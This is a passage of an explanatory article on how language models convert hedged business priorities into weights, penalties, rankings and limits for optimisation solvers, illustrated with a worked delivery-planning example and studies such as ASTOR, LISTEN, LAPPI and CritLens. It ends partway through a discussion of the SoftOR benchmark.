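# How language models turn soft business priorities into objective weights and penalties

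## How a stated priority becomes part of an objective function

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best choice among those that meet a set of requirements. Hospitals use it to schedule nurses, and delivery firms use it to assign orders to couriers. A program called a solver does the search, but it accepts only a mathematical description of the problem, which for decades a specialist had to write. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write much of that description from ordinary words. Researchers call this autoformulation.

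Managers' descriptions of a problem contain priorities as well as facts. A manager might type "mostly minimise cost, but keep customers happy", which no solver can run. Someone or something must first decide how much money the firm will spend to spare a customer a late delivery. The manager is the stakeholder, the person whose priorities the optimisation should serve, but may never have thought about that trade-off. People who build these systems disagree about what the language model should do next. It could infer a number from the wording, rank the goals without using a number, ask the manager first, or produce several plans and let someone else choose.

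### From text to plan

Every optimisation model has decision variables, constraints and an objective function. Decision variables are whatever the planner controls, such as which van carries which parcel. Constraints rule some combinations out. The objective function is a formula that gives each remaining plan a single score, and the solver looks for the lowest score (or the highest, where the aim is to maximise something). Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, write the general form as

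minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i and hⱼ(x) = 0 for every j

Here x is the list of all decision variables, f is the objective, and the g's and h's are the constraints. The g's are inequalities. For example, if a van holds 80 parcels, then "parcels on board minus 80" must be zero or less. The h's are equations, such as the rule that each parcel travels exactly once.

A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks it, however good the plan's score. Preferences are rarely that strict. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) gives the example of a hospital manager who must cover every shift but may not be able to honour a nurse's wish to avoid nights. The wish is a soft constraint, which a plan may break in exchange for a penalty in the objective, and the size of that penalty has to be chosen.

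Autoformulation turns the description into code that a solver runs to produce a plan. Astorga and colleagues split this into two steps, from text to mathematical model and from model to solver code. They treat each step as a draw from a probability distribution, where p(m | d) is the chance of getting the model m from the description d, and p(c | m) is the chance of getting the code c from that model. This allows for one description leading to many different models. Their own system writes the parameters and decision variables first, then the objective, then the equations, and finally the inequalities, with each stage building on the earlier ones.

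Most of the difficulty is in translating text into mathematics. Crashes are easier to fix because the language model gets an error message and can try again. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "syntactic errors" for code that crashes or that the solver reports as infeasible. In a semantic error, the code runs and returns a value, but the mathematics doesn't match the intent of the problem. Semantic errors were more common on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems. Three rounds of self-correction fixed 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones.

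A badly chosen weight on a preference is even harder to notice. The code runs at any weight, and the solver returns a plan that is optimal for that weight. There also isn't always an intent to check the weight against. Astorga and colleagues judge a formulation mainly by how accurately it reflects the description, and if the description never mentions the weight, a formulation with a weight of 20 is about as accurate as one with a weight of 700.

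### Four ways to write a priority down

An invented example makes the differences easy to check by hand. A dispatcher has five delivery plans for tomorrow and can run only one.

| Plan | Cost | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 40 |
| B | $11,000 | 20 |
| C | $13,000 | 5 |
| D | $16,000 | 0 |
| E | $12,500 | 12 |

Of any two of the five plans, one is cheaper and the other has fewer late deliveries. Each plan is therefore Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other plan is better on one goal without being worse on another. A sixth plan at $13,500 with 8 late deliveries would not be Pareto-efficient, because plan C costs less and has fewer late deliveries.

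The optimization model needs five yes-or-no variables, a to e, and one hard constraint, a + b + c + d + e = 1, so that the solver picks exactly one plan. Cost is 10,000a + 11,000b + 13,000c + 16,000d + 12,500e, and late deliveries are 40a + 20b + 5c + 12e. The arithmetic of the trade-off is the same in real problems, but they don't come as a tidy table. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a dispatch problem at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway that had 349 orders and 284 couriers in one snapshot. The software generates thousands of possible assignments before it looks for the best combination.

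What the model still lacks is an objective that turns two goals into one score or one order of preference. Operations researchers call that conversion scalarisation, and a common version of it is the weighted sum, which multiplies each goal by a number and adds the results:

minimise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x), with every w at zero or above

De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, have the weights add up to 1, but only the ratios between them affect the answer. Divide the whole formula by the weight on cost and the delivery problem becomes

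minimise cost + p × late deliveries

where p is the weight on lateness divided by the weight on cost. With cost in dollars, p is an exchange rate: the number of dollars the objective gives up to avoid one late delivery.

Which plan comes out best depends on p. A and B tie when 10,000 + 40p = 11,000 + 20p, which gives p = 50. That is simply the price of the switch. B costs $1,000 more than A and avoids 20 late deliveries, so each one avoided costs $50. Going from B to C costs $2,000 for 15 fewer late deliveries, or about $133 each, and going from C to D costs $3,000 for the last 5, or $600 each. These values are breakpoints, exchange rates at which the best plan changes. A is best while p is below $50, B from $50 to $133, C from $133 to $600, and D above $600. The scores at four values of p, with the lowest in bold, bear this out:

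| Plan | p = $20 | p = $100 | p = $300 | p = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10,800** | 14,000 | 22,000 | 50,000 |
| B | 11,400 | **13,000** | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| C | 13,100 | 13,500 | **14,500** | 18,000 |
| D | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | **16,000** |
| E | 12,740 | 13,700 | 16,100 | 24,500 |

Between two breakpoints, the exact value of p makes no difference. The same vans go out whether a language model sets p to $140 or $590. But raising p from $130 to $140 crosses a breakpoint, which adds $2,000 to the bill and removes 15 late deliveries.

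If the code omits p, the optimisation software uses a default. *Multiple Objectives*, a manual page for the commercial solver Gurobi, lists a default weight of 1.0 for each goal. AMPL's *Multiple objectives* describes a similar default in its modelling language, where the software adds all the goals together unless the modeller changes the weights. With cost in dollars, a weight of 1 prices a late delivery at $1, and the solver returns plan A. With cost in thousands of dollars, the same weight prices a late delivery at $1,000 and the solver returns plan D, though nobody has expressed a view about customers in either case.

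A penalty on a violation works from a target. The objective charges a plan only for the amount by which it misses the target:

minimise f₀(x) + w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + …

Here f₀ is the main goal, such as cost. Each v measures how far a plan breaks one soft constraint, and it is zero if the plan meets the preference. Each w is a penalty weight, the amount added to the objective per unit of violation. If the manager writes "ideally no more than 15 late deliveries", v is the larger of zero and (late deliveries − 15), so A breaks the preference by 25, B breaks it by 5, and the other plans meet it. The solver now returns A for a penalty weight below $50, B from $50 to $300, and E above $300. It never returns C or D, because reducing late deliveries below the target doesn't improve the objective. If the target is zero, the penalty applies to every late delivery, and the objective is again cost + p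 × late deliveries.

"The larger of zero and something" is awkward for solvers because the formula has a kink in it. GAMS's *Soft Constraints*, a manual page for another modelling language, shows the standard way round this. The modeller adds a new variable v and requires both v ≥ 0 and v ≥ late deliveries − 15. Because the solver is minimising, it sets v to the larger of these two lower bounds. The page also allows the absolute value of the violation or its square as the penalty, and choosing between them is also a choice about priorities. Squaring the number of late deliveries, for example, means the 40th adds 79 times as much to the penalty as the first. The page's example is a tiny problem that has no solution because its constraints contradict one another. Softening two of them, with penalty weights of 5 and 2, makes the problem solvable. The modeller chooses these weights, and the software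 uses 1 for any weight left out.

A lexicographic objective needs no weights between its levels. It settles the top-ranked goal first and uses lower goals only to choose among the plans that remain:

lex min (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₘ(x))

The name comes from the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Gurobi implements the method as a series of passes, one for each priority level, and combines goals at the same level using their weights. In the delivery problem, ranking cost first gives A and ranking lateness first gives D. No two plans tie on either goal, so the lower-ranked goal never affects the choice. The modeller can relax the ranking by letting later passes worsen the top goal by a set amount. If cost ranks first with $2,500 of slack, the next pass searches all plans costing up to $12,500 and returns E, which has the fewest late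 deliveries among them.

It is also possible to optimise one goal and put a limit on the rest:

minimise f₁(x), subject to f₂(x) ≤ ε₂, …, fₘ(x) ≤ εₘ

Mathematicians call this the epsilon-constraint method, after the Greek letter used for the limits. Minimising cost with at most 15 late deliveries rules out A and B, and E is the cheapest plan left. Any limit from 12 to 19 also gives E, while a limit from 20 to 39 gives B, one from 5 to 11 gives C, and anything tighter gives D. If no plan can meet the limit, as with a budget of $9,000 when minimising late deliveries, the solver returns nothing. De Weer and colleagues, who study the design of structures such as bridges, consider this a serious drawback.

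### A plan that no weight selects

Plan E is the best plan under a limit, under a penalty with a target of 15, and under a ranking with some slack, but no value of p makes it the best plan for cost + p × late deliveries. E beats B only if p is above $187.50, because it costs $1,500 more and avoids 8 late deliveries. It beats C only if p is below about $71, because C costs only $500 more than E and avoids another 7. E comes closest at the value of p where B and C tie, but its total there is still $433 higher than theirs.

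E is an unsupported plan, which means that it is Pareto-efficient but no weighted sum selects it. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) defines a solution as supported if some set of positive weights makes it optimal. If the plans are plotted with late deliveries along the bottom and cost up the side, choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler, at an angle fixed by p, up from the lower left until it touches a plan. The ruler can touch only plans on the outer edge. The straight line between B and C passes through $12,067 at 12 late deliveries, and E, at $12,500, lies above it, so the ruler always reaches B or C before E.

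A dispatcher who has one day to plan and has promised a client no more than 15 late deliveries may still want E, because only one plan can run that day. A firm that can alternate between plans would do better to run B on seven days out of fifteen and C on the other eight. It would average 12 late deliveries a day, the same as E, and save $433 a day.

De Weer and colleagues set out the long-settled mathematical results. If every weight is above zero, the resulting plan is always Pareto-efficient, but weights can recover every Pareto-efficient plan only under a convexity condition, which roughly means that the outer edge of the set of achievable scores has no dents. A limit can recover any Pareto-efficient plan without that condition if it is set at the plan's own score on the limited goal. Choices among whole plans, routes or shifts tend to produce dents. *A simple and efficient dichotomic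 search algorithm* (2019) notes that in problems with whole-number decisions and several goals, most of the efficient solutions may be unsupported, meaning that no set of positive weights can recover them.

So the form of the objective can matter more than the number inside it. Ceyhan makes the general point that a stakeholder can get no better outcome than the best one the available forms of objective can produce. The dispatch software at Just Eat Takeaway accepts weighted sums and rankings but no limits on the goals. If a manager with similar software prefers E among the five plans and the language model writes a weighted sum, no value of p will select E, even if the model knows exactly what the manager wants.

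### What "mostly minimise cost" leaves out

"Mostly" is a hedged phrase, wording that signals a priority without giving its size. It still makes plan D unlikely, because D needs a p above $600, lateness ranked first, or a limit below 5, and none of these fits easily with a manager who mostly wants to save money. Each of the other four plans follows from a reasonable reading. Ranking cost first and using customers as a tie-breaker gives A, and a price of $100 per late delivery gives B. If "keep customers happy" is a requirement rather than a wish, a limit of 15 late deliveries gives E and a limit of 10 gives C. Depending on the reading, the same sentence leads to a bill of between $10,000 and $13,000.

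A tempting shortcut is to read "mostly" as 80% and write 0.8 × cost + 0.2 × late deliveries. In raw units that makes p equal to 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 cents per late delivery, and the solver returns A. Few managers who ask for happy customers have 25 cents in mind. (Normalisation, which rescales goals in different units before weighting them, would give another figure again.)

A stated priority leaves the form of the objective as open as the numbers in it. In ParetoChat, the system Ceyhan describes, a language model translates each user request into an objective for the solver. In one session on a past dispatch problem, the user typed "Now minimize delivery delay" and the model wrote a lexicographic objective, under which no saving in the other goals could justify an extra minute of delivery delay. The user then typed "Now minimize pickup duration", a request with the same grammar, and the model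 wrote a weighted sum. It put a weight of 1.0 on pickup duration and 0.1 on each of the other two goals, so ten minutes off the other goals were worth one minute of pickup duration.

Happiness isn't recorded directly in the data, so a firm has to choose a measure for it. The delivery example counts late deliveries, but a firm could instead add up the minutes of delay, use the worst delay, or count complaints. Suppose that B's 20 late deliveries are each five minutes late and E's 12 are each an hour late. B then has 100 minutes of delay and E has 720. B is now better than E on both goals, so E is no longer Pareto-efficient and is ruled out before anyone chooses a weight.

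Companies that set up such systems by hand make these decisions ahead of time. Just Eat Takeaway measures its dispatching by total pickup delay, total delivery delay and total travel time to the pickup point, all in minutes. Ceyhan reports that the software uses preset weights or a preset ranking, which the company can adjust to its business preferences in each market. When a language model receives only the manager's sentence, it has to choose the measures and weights itself or find out what they should be. If it assumes p = 100 without saying so, the resulting plan looks the same as one based on the manager's own figure.

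### What the benchmarks tested

How often language models turn soft priorities into weights and penalties, and how badly, was largely unknown before 2026, because most tests of autoformulation used problems without soft priorities. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) describes NL4Opt as a set of 245 competition problems that test turning text into linear programs, and IndustryOR as 100 industrial problems that span linear, integer and nonlinear models. These descriptions classify the problems by type of algebra. Goel and colleagues, who built the SoftOR benchmark to fill the gap, say existing benchmarks focus on feasibility constraints and a single numerical objective.

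The usual way of marking answers, which Goel and colleagues call solution accuracy, has the same limitation. Each problem comes with a correct optimal value. An evaluator runs the language model's formulation through a solver and counts it as right only if the result matches that value within a small tolerance. This works for "minimise cost, with at most 15 late deliveries", where the correct value is $12,500, but "mostly minimise cost, but keep customers happy" has no correct value until somebody chooses p, and the test then measures agreement with that person's choice. Even for simpler problems, the answer keys can be wrong. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) found a surprisingly high error rate in the benchmark datasets and had to clean them before it could compare systems fairly.

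In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated problems of ten standard types and then altered the wording, the objective or the constraints. Extra constraints hurt accuracy badly, while altered objectives made almost no difference, so they concluded that constraints are the main bottleneck. This doesn't show that objectives are easy to get right, because they altered the objectives only by adding a random constant. Adding $5,000 to the cost of every delivery plan, for example, leaves the same plan best at any p. Testing whether the language model gets a trade-off right would require a problem that contains one and a change that affects it, such as raising p from $100 to $200.

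## Letting the model infer the weights

A solver requires numerical weights, so if a manager gives none, it will use others, even if only the software's default of 1. A language model should be able to infer better weights than that default. Its training text includes textbooks, case studies and contracts in which firms trade money against delays, so the weights it infers have a fair chance of being roughly the right size.

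The guess doesn't have to be precise. Any price between $133 and $600 per late delivery gives plan C, so a model that is wrong by a factor of two can still return the plan the manager would have picked. If the guess is too low for that, the manager sees 40 late deliveries in the plan and complains, and the model raises the price and runs the solver again. Asking the manager for a number at the start may not work, because few people know such prices offhand. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye et al., 2025) argues that people have no quick way to state their preferences accurately. Many end up looking through a long list of options by hand, which can tire them and lead to poor decisions.

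### Three weights for a charging station

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unified Electric Vehicles-Charging Station-Grid Optimization*, simulated a public charging station for electric cars, with 20 charging points, solar panels and a battery. Drivers want cheap and quick charging, the station's owner wants profit, and the grid operator wants to avoid heavy loads. Software agents set the charging price, the power that each car receives and the power that the station draws from the grid. They learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher score, known as the reward. Here the reward is a weighted sum:

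reward = c₁ × drivers' score + c₂ × station's score + c₃ × grid's score

The program first rescales each of the three scores to run from −10 to 20. The weights come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It receives a description of the three objectives and of what is happening at the station, and it returns three numbers between 0 and 3 that add up to 3, along with reasons for them. One sample answer gives the station 0.9, the grid 0.6 and the drivers 1.5. An explanation for the drivers' weight mentioned that 18 cars were charging and that several had to leave at 7 or 8 o'clock.

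The program then checks that each weight lies in the allowed range and that the total is 3. If either check fails, it reports the error to the model and requests new weights. These checks catch arithmetic errors, but they would accept an answer that gave all 3 points to the station. To limit calls, the program consults the model at most once every 100 training episodes, and only if one party has earned more than the other two combined. The researchers chose that rule themselves, and it also reflects a judgement about fairness.

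In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the system had an average queue of 3.0 cars, while a version with fixed weights had 7.3. Drivers paid 64% less for charging, and the pressure on the grid was 90% lower. The station's daily profit was also 45% lower, although it varied a great deal between runs, so a station owner might not consider the system an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider it one because their overall index counts the three parties equally, a weighting they chose by hand.

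Systems with similar index scores can also differ greatly in what drivers pay and what the station earns. When o3-mini, another OpenAI model, replaced GPT-4o, the index rose only from 2.20 to 2.22, but the station's profit and the drivers' charging bill both more than tripled. The language model also chose which data the agents could use, so the weights may explain only part of these increases. No driver or station owner had any say in which system was better.

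### Scores from a conversation

The charging model works from the state of the station, without any stated preferences. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) starts with the user's own words. In its trip planner, a traveller names a city and describes what they would like to see, and GPT-4 suggests places with reasons. The traveller keeps the places that appeal, describes the kind of day they want and sets a limit on its total length. GPT-4 then scores each place from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit will take. Google Maps supplies the travel times, and a solver finds the route. Kuroki and colleagues have the traveller enter the time limit directly because people usually know such limits, and they leave the scores to GPT-4.

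The scores determine most of the trade-offs. If a museum scores 5 and a market scores 1, the solver will drop four markets to fit in one museum. A traveller who asked for culture rather than shopping may agree with that trade-off but didn't specify it.

The designers fixed a second trade-off in the objective:

maximise 1.0 × total score − 0.1 × total time

GPT-4 estimates visits in hours. If the formula also uses hours, ten hours count as much as one point, so the time term mostly breaks ties, as the designers intended. If the formula used minutes with the same coefficients, ten minutes would count as much as one point. The solver would then skip every two-hour visit, because even a perfect score of 10 would offset only 100 minutes.

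Twelve people tested the planner. Each planned a day out in each of three cities they had never visited, using two versions of LAPPI and, for comparison, Google Maps with web search and ChatGPT as optional extras. They found LAPPI more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools, and they had more confidence in its plans. Four of the 12 plans made with the ordinary tools broke the ten-hour limit, while none of LAPPI's did. But Kuroki and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people thought the plans reflected their preferences (p = 0.174, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The two versions of LAPPI received median ratings of 6 and 5.5 out of 7, and people rated the ordinary tools about as highly. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it offers no evidence that inferred scores match people's wishes better than their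 own planning does.

LAPPI looks better on another of the study's measures. Its routes collected a total score of about 39 with a single GPT-4 model, compared with 28 when GPT-4 planned the route without a solver. GPT-4 assigned the scores behind both totals, so the comparison shows that the solver maximises the total score effectively, but not whether the scores were right.

Travellers could change their request and rerun the planner as often as they liked, and supporters of inference rely on this kind of correction. But one participant wanted to know why LAPPI had left out certain places, and the system gave no explanation. Users will find it hard to correct a score if they don't know that it is the problem.

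### A test against people's own rankings

Jovine and colleagues went further and compared a model's choices with people's own rankings. The four problems were two flight searches, a choice of headphones and a choice among 4,938 exam timetables for a university. For each problem, someone with experience of the task wrote down their priorities and then ranked between 11 and 16 of the options. The model received the written priorities but not the ranking.

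In one version of LISTEN, the model writes a weight for each numerical attribute, such as price or battery life. A program rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, calculates the weighted sum and finds the option with the highest total. The model then receives that option in its original units, together with details such as the brand, and revises the weights. Another version uses no weights; the model picks the best option from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners.

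The inferred weights worked best where a weighted sum could easily select the person's favourites. Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each problem and counted how often the winner was an option the person had ranked. This happened 34% of the time in the easier flight search, 5.5% for the headphones and 0.15% for the exam timetables. The headphones figure rose to 24% after the researchers removed strict requirements, such as a firm budget, from the written priorities, and the inferred weights then picked much better headphones. Weighted sums handle strict requirements badly, just as no price per late delivery could select plan E. The batch method did well with and without the strict requirements.

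Four other people chose options after reading the same written priorities. Their best choices were very good, but many of their picks were not on the original person's ranked list, and LISTEN's picks were on it more consistently. Four people is a small sample, but the result still helps the case for letting a model infer the weights, because a human analyst given the same sentence by the manager also has to guess.

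### Comparing goals in pairs

A model may find it easier to compare two goals than to set every weight at once. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, works this way. The person making the decision compares the goals in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that two goals are equally important, a 3 that one is slightly more important, a 5 strongly so, and a 9 extremely so. Suppose that the dispatcher also cares about drivers' overtime. The comparisons might look like this, with each entry showing how many times as important the goal in the row is as the goal in the column:

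| | Cost | Lateness | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Lateness | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Overtime | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The entries below the diagonal follow from those above it. If cost is three times as important as lateness, lateness is one third as important as cost. These judgements don't quite agree with each other, because cost is 3 times as important as lateness and lateness is 2 times as important as overtime, which would make cost 6 times as important as overtime. The dispatcher said 5. The method therefore needs weights that fit all the judgements reasonably well. Call the table A and the list of weights w. The weights are the solution of

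A w = λw

for the largest possible λ. Mathematicians call this w the principal eigenvector. Here the weights come to 0.65 for cost, 0.23 for lateness and 0.12 for overtime, and λ is 3.004.

If the judgements agreed perfectly, λ would equal n, the number of goals. Any disagreement makes it larger, and the method uses the excess to measure consistency:

consistency index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index

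The random index is the average consistency index of tables filled with random judgements. For three goals, it is 0.58. Analysts usually accept a table if its consistency ratio is below 0.1, and the dispatcher's ratio is 0.003. If the dispatcher had called cost and overtime equally important and left the other judgements alone, the ratio would be 0.32.

Language models often fail this check. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people choose products such as printers from customer reviews. GPT-5.2 proposes the criteria and compares them in pairs, but only 57.3% of its tables passed. The tool repairs the rest by searching for a nearby table that uses only the 1–9 scale and passes the check. This search succeeded on all 117 tables in the experiment.

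People also find the method hard. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) introduced LEGAL-AHP, a set of legal questions that pairs of master's students in law answered using the method. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. The students' task differs too much from GPT-5.2's to show that the model is more consistent than law students.

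Han and colleagues also compared models with the student annotators whose work they kept. With a single prompt that described the whole process, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the students' final answers 80% of the time. With a sequence of three prompts, one for each stage, agreement fell to 61%. But when a different language model judged the criteria, it found the three-prompt version's closest to the students' on 40 of 75 questions, against 13 for the single prompt. The three-prompt version's criteria looked more like the students', but it reached their answers less often, so agreement on an answer is weak evidence that a model and a person weigh the same things. Han and colleagues didn't compare the weights themselves.

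The process didn't help every model. On the legal questions, the single prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.3%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 68.3% to 66.7% with the single prompt and to 43.3% with the three-prompt sequence. Accuracy could be measured because legal questions like whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs a contract for the sale of a microwave have official answers. There is no official answer for how much a particular firm should pay to avoid a late delivery, so a model's answer to that can't be tested the same way.

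### Consistent with whom?

A low consistency ratio shows that a set of judgements agree with each other, but they can still misrepresent the stakeholder's priorities. Reversing every comparison in the dispatcher's table makes overtime five times as important as cost and changes the weights to 0.11 for cost, 0.31 for lateness and 0.58 for overtime. The consistency ratio is still 0.003, so both tables pass the check although they describe opposite priorities. With only cost and lateness to compare, the check is useless because a single judgement cannot be inconsistent.

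A vice president of procurement told Wu and colleagues that a design team buying a printer cares most about colour accuracy, while a finance department choosing from the same printers cares more about fast double-sided printing. Each team could produce a perfectly consistent table. So could a model that knows only that the company needs printers, but the model's table might suit neither team.

The repair procedure in CritLens illustrates this. Wu and colleagues found that users often want to change the model's initial weights after reading some reviews. A user can drag the weights to new values, and the software then looks for a consistent table of judgements that matches them as closely as possible. This is sensible because it keeps the user's priorities and adjusts the judgements to fit. It also means that software can make a wide range of priorities consistent after the fact. Newer language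 models will probably pass the consistency check more often, but that won't make their priorities any closer to the stakeholder's.

### The same weights on different scales

Even if the model understands the stakeholder perfectly, its weights can still produce the wrong plan, because the effect of a weight depends on the units of the number it multiplies. Suppose that a model reads the manager's request and settles on 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for lateness. The price it has put on a late delivery is

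p = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (cost divisor ÷ lateness divisor)

where the divisors are the numbers by which the code divides each goal before weighting it. If the code uses raw units, both divisors are 1 and p is $0.43. Many programmers would instead divide each goal by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Over plans A to D, cost has a range of $6,000 and lateness has a range of 40 deliveries, so p is $64. Dividing each goal by its highest value, $16,000 for cost and 40 for lateness, makes p $171.

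| The code divides each goal by | Price of a late delivery | Best plan | Weights on lateness that give plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.43 | A | 99.3% to 99.8% |
| Its range | $64 | B | 47% to 80% |
| Its highest value | $171 | C | 25% to 60% |

All three versions of the code use weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but they return three different plans. As the last column shows, getting plan C requires giving lateness more than 99% of the weight in one version, while 30% is more than enough in another. A model therefore can't usefully rate the importance of lateness out of 100 without information about how the code will scale it.

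The 1–9 scale of the analytic hierarchy process has the same problem. The highest rating it allows in favour of customers makes lateness nine times as important as cost. In raw units, that puts the price of a late delivery at $9, so the solver returns plan A, which has the most late deliveries. The charging controller uses rescaled scores, which avoids the worst of the problem, but a weight of 1.5 for the drivers has no fixed value in money, because that value depends on which real outcomes Zhang and colleagues matched to scores of −10 and 20.

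Dividing by the range also means that removing a plan the solver wouldn't have chosen can change which plan is best. Suppose plan D drops out because the extra drivers it needs are on holiday. At $64 per late delivery the solver was going to choose B anyway, so losing D shouldn't matter. But without D the range of cost shrinks from $6,000 to $3,000 and the range of lateness from 40 to 35. The price of a late delivery falls to $37, and the best plan changes from B to A, even though the manager's priorities and the model's weights are the same. In a real problem with thousands of possible plans, the code would also have to calculate or estimate the ranges before it could apply the weights.

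### Penalties that are too small or too large

Poor scaling can cancel a preference. If the penalty for each late delivery is below $50, the solver returns plan A, the same plan it would return if the manager had never mentioned customers. Someone reading the code might still assume the preference had an effect, because it has its own variable and weight.

A penalty above $600 causes the opposite problem. It turns the manager's preference into a hard constraint, so the solver returns plan D, which has no late deliveries and costs $6,000 more than plan A. A model that chooses penalties in powers of ten could easily make either mistake, because $1 and $10 have no effect, $1,000 acts as a hard constraint, and only $100 produces a compromise. The upper threshold also depends on how the model writes the preference. With a target of 15 late deliveries, it drops to $300.

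Very large penalties can hide waste elsewhere in a plan. Suppose a modeller sets the penalty at $1 million per late delivery to make the solver avoid lateness, and a snowstorm then makes 20 late deliveries unavoidable. Every plan's total then includes at least $20 million in penalties. Solvers often stop once they are within a small percentage of the best possible total, so a solver that stops within 0.01% could return a plan that costs $2,000 more than necessary.

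Supporters of inference can reply that these are bookkeeping problems that software can fix. The simplest fix is to have the model state a price in fixed units, such as $100 per late delivery, rather than a share of importance. If the code later measures cost in thousands of dollars, it converts the price to 0.1 and the plan stays the same. A firm that prefers weights adding up to 1 can choose its divisors once, say $6,000 and 40 deliveries, and keep them when plans are added or removed. Removing plan D then leaves the price at $64, and the solver still returns plan B.

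A few extra runs of the solver will catch many of the remaining mistakes. A program can find the cheapest plan, here A, and the plan with the fewest late deliveries, here D. If the model's weight also gives A, the preference may be having no effect, and if it gives D, the preference may be acting as a hard rule. The program can then halve and double the weight to see how close it is to a breakpoint. At a price of $64, doubling to $128 still gives plan B, but halving to $32 gives plan A, so a manager who prefers B has a fairly narrow margin.

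LISTEN already includes a check of this kind. Jovine and colleagues show the model its chosen option in real units, so it can raise the weight on price when a flight is too expensive, without any information about how the program scales its inputs. A dispatch system could do the same by showing the model the number of late deliveries in each plan.

These measures can ensure that the solver uses the price the model intended, but they can't establish that the manager would have chosen that price. Prices of $100 and $200 per late delivery both avoid the two extremes, but $100 gives plan B and $200 gives plan C, which costs $2,000 more. The choice between them depends on how the model interprets "mostly", and that interpretation may change from one run to another.

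## Ranking the priorities instead of weighting them

A manager who writes "mostly minimise cost, but keep customers happy" has said which goal comes first, but not how many dollars a late delivery is worth. People often call one priority essential and another nice to have, but seldom attach a figure to either. Supporters of ranking conclude that the language model should write down the order and leave out the number. Lexicographic objectives and labels that mark wishes as hard or soft don't need a price per late delivery, so the model has less to invent.

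Ranking also avoids a problem with weighted objectives, where changing a goal's units can change the best plan even if the weights stay the same. A lexicographic objective compares plans on one goal at a time, so the best plan is the same whether the code measures cost in dollars, in thousands of dollars or as a share of the budget.

Some organisations have strict rankings. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) describes a scheduling problem in which the total time that technicians spend on jobs always takes priority over the cost of their vehicles. An organisation with this ranking doesn't need a language model to estimate how much fuel an hour of work is worth.

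### A grammar for preferences

ASTOR, the system that Goel and colleagues built, can express such rankings directly. Its language model receives the problem in words, along with a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid expressions. It returns a syntax tree, not solver code, and the tree's branches hold the optimisation model's variables, hard constraints, preferences and objective. An ordinary program then repairs small slips such as a misplaced bracket, checks the tree against the required format and compiles it into code for the Gurobi solver. The language model runs only once, and every later step is deterministic, so the same tree always produces the same code.

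Each preference in the tree has a condition, such as "the hotel costs at most $100", and either a weight or a priority level. If the model chooses priority levels, the objective is

lex min (V₁(x), …, V_K(x), f₀(x))

Here V₁ is the number of top-level preferences that plan x breaks, V_K is the number it breaks at the lowest level, and f₀ is the main goal, such as cost. Cost is used only to choose among the plans that remain after the last level of preferences.

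Goel and colleagues illustrate how ranking differs from a weighted sum with the example of a nurse, Alice, who must work at least two eight-hour shifts. She strongly prefers to work on Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work on Thursday, while her manager wants to minimise her hours. If the objective adds 3 points for each strong preference it breaks and 1 point for the slight one, giving Alice the Thursday shift would add eight hours to save one point, so the solver assigns only Monday and Tuesday. The lexicographic version ranks all her preferences ahead of her hours, so it assigns all three days.

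For the weighted sum to give the same answer, each request would need a penalty above 8, meaning the manager would pay for a full extra shift to grant any one of them. The word "slightly" ranks Thursday below the other two days but doesn't limit what the ward will pay for it.

A formal grammar doesn't require a ranking, and ASTOR's grammar also accepts weights. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) presents another formal language with its own compiler. The language model chooses measures such as completion time and overcapacity from a fixed list and gives each one a weight. The compiler prevents mistakes such as miscounting or optimising in the wrong direction, but the weights still come from the language model. Any gain in accuracy from a grammar is therefore weak evidence that ranking helps.

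### Which words make a rule

Goel and colleagues tested ASTOR on SoftOR, their benchmark of 355 problems. The correct answers to 340 of them use a lexicographic objective, and the other 15, which concern nurse rosters, use weights. More than half of the 340 are travel-planning problems, which Goel and colleagues adapted from an existing benchmark called TravelPlanner. They sorted each traveller's wishes by wording:

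| Level | Some of the wording |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | must, need, cannot, avoid, do not plan |
| Strong preference | should, important, intend to, plan to |
| Weak preference | would like, hope, ideally, rather not |

The levels follow a distinction in linguistics between what must hold, what a speaker plans and what a speaker wants. If a clause contains wording from several levels, the hard reading usually applies. Wording that is not on the list counts as a weak preference and goes to a person for review, although all 180 travel problems contained some wording that is.

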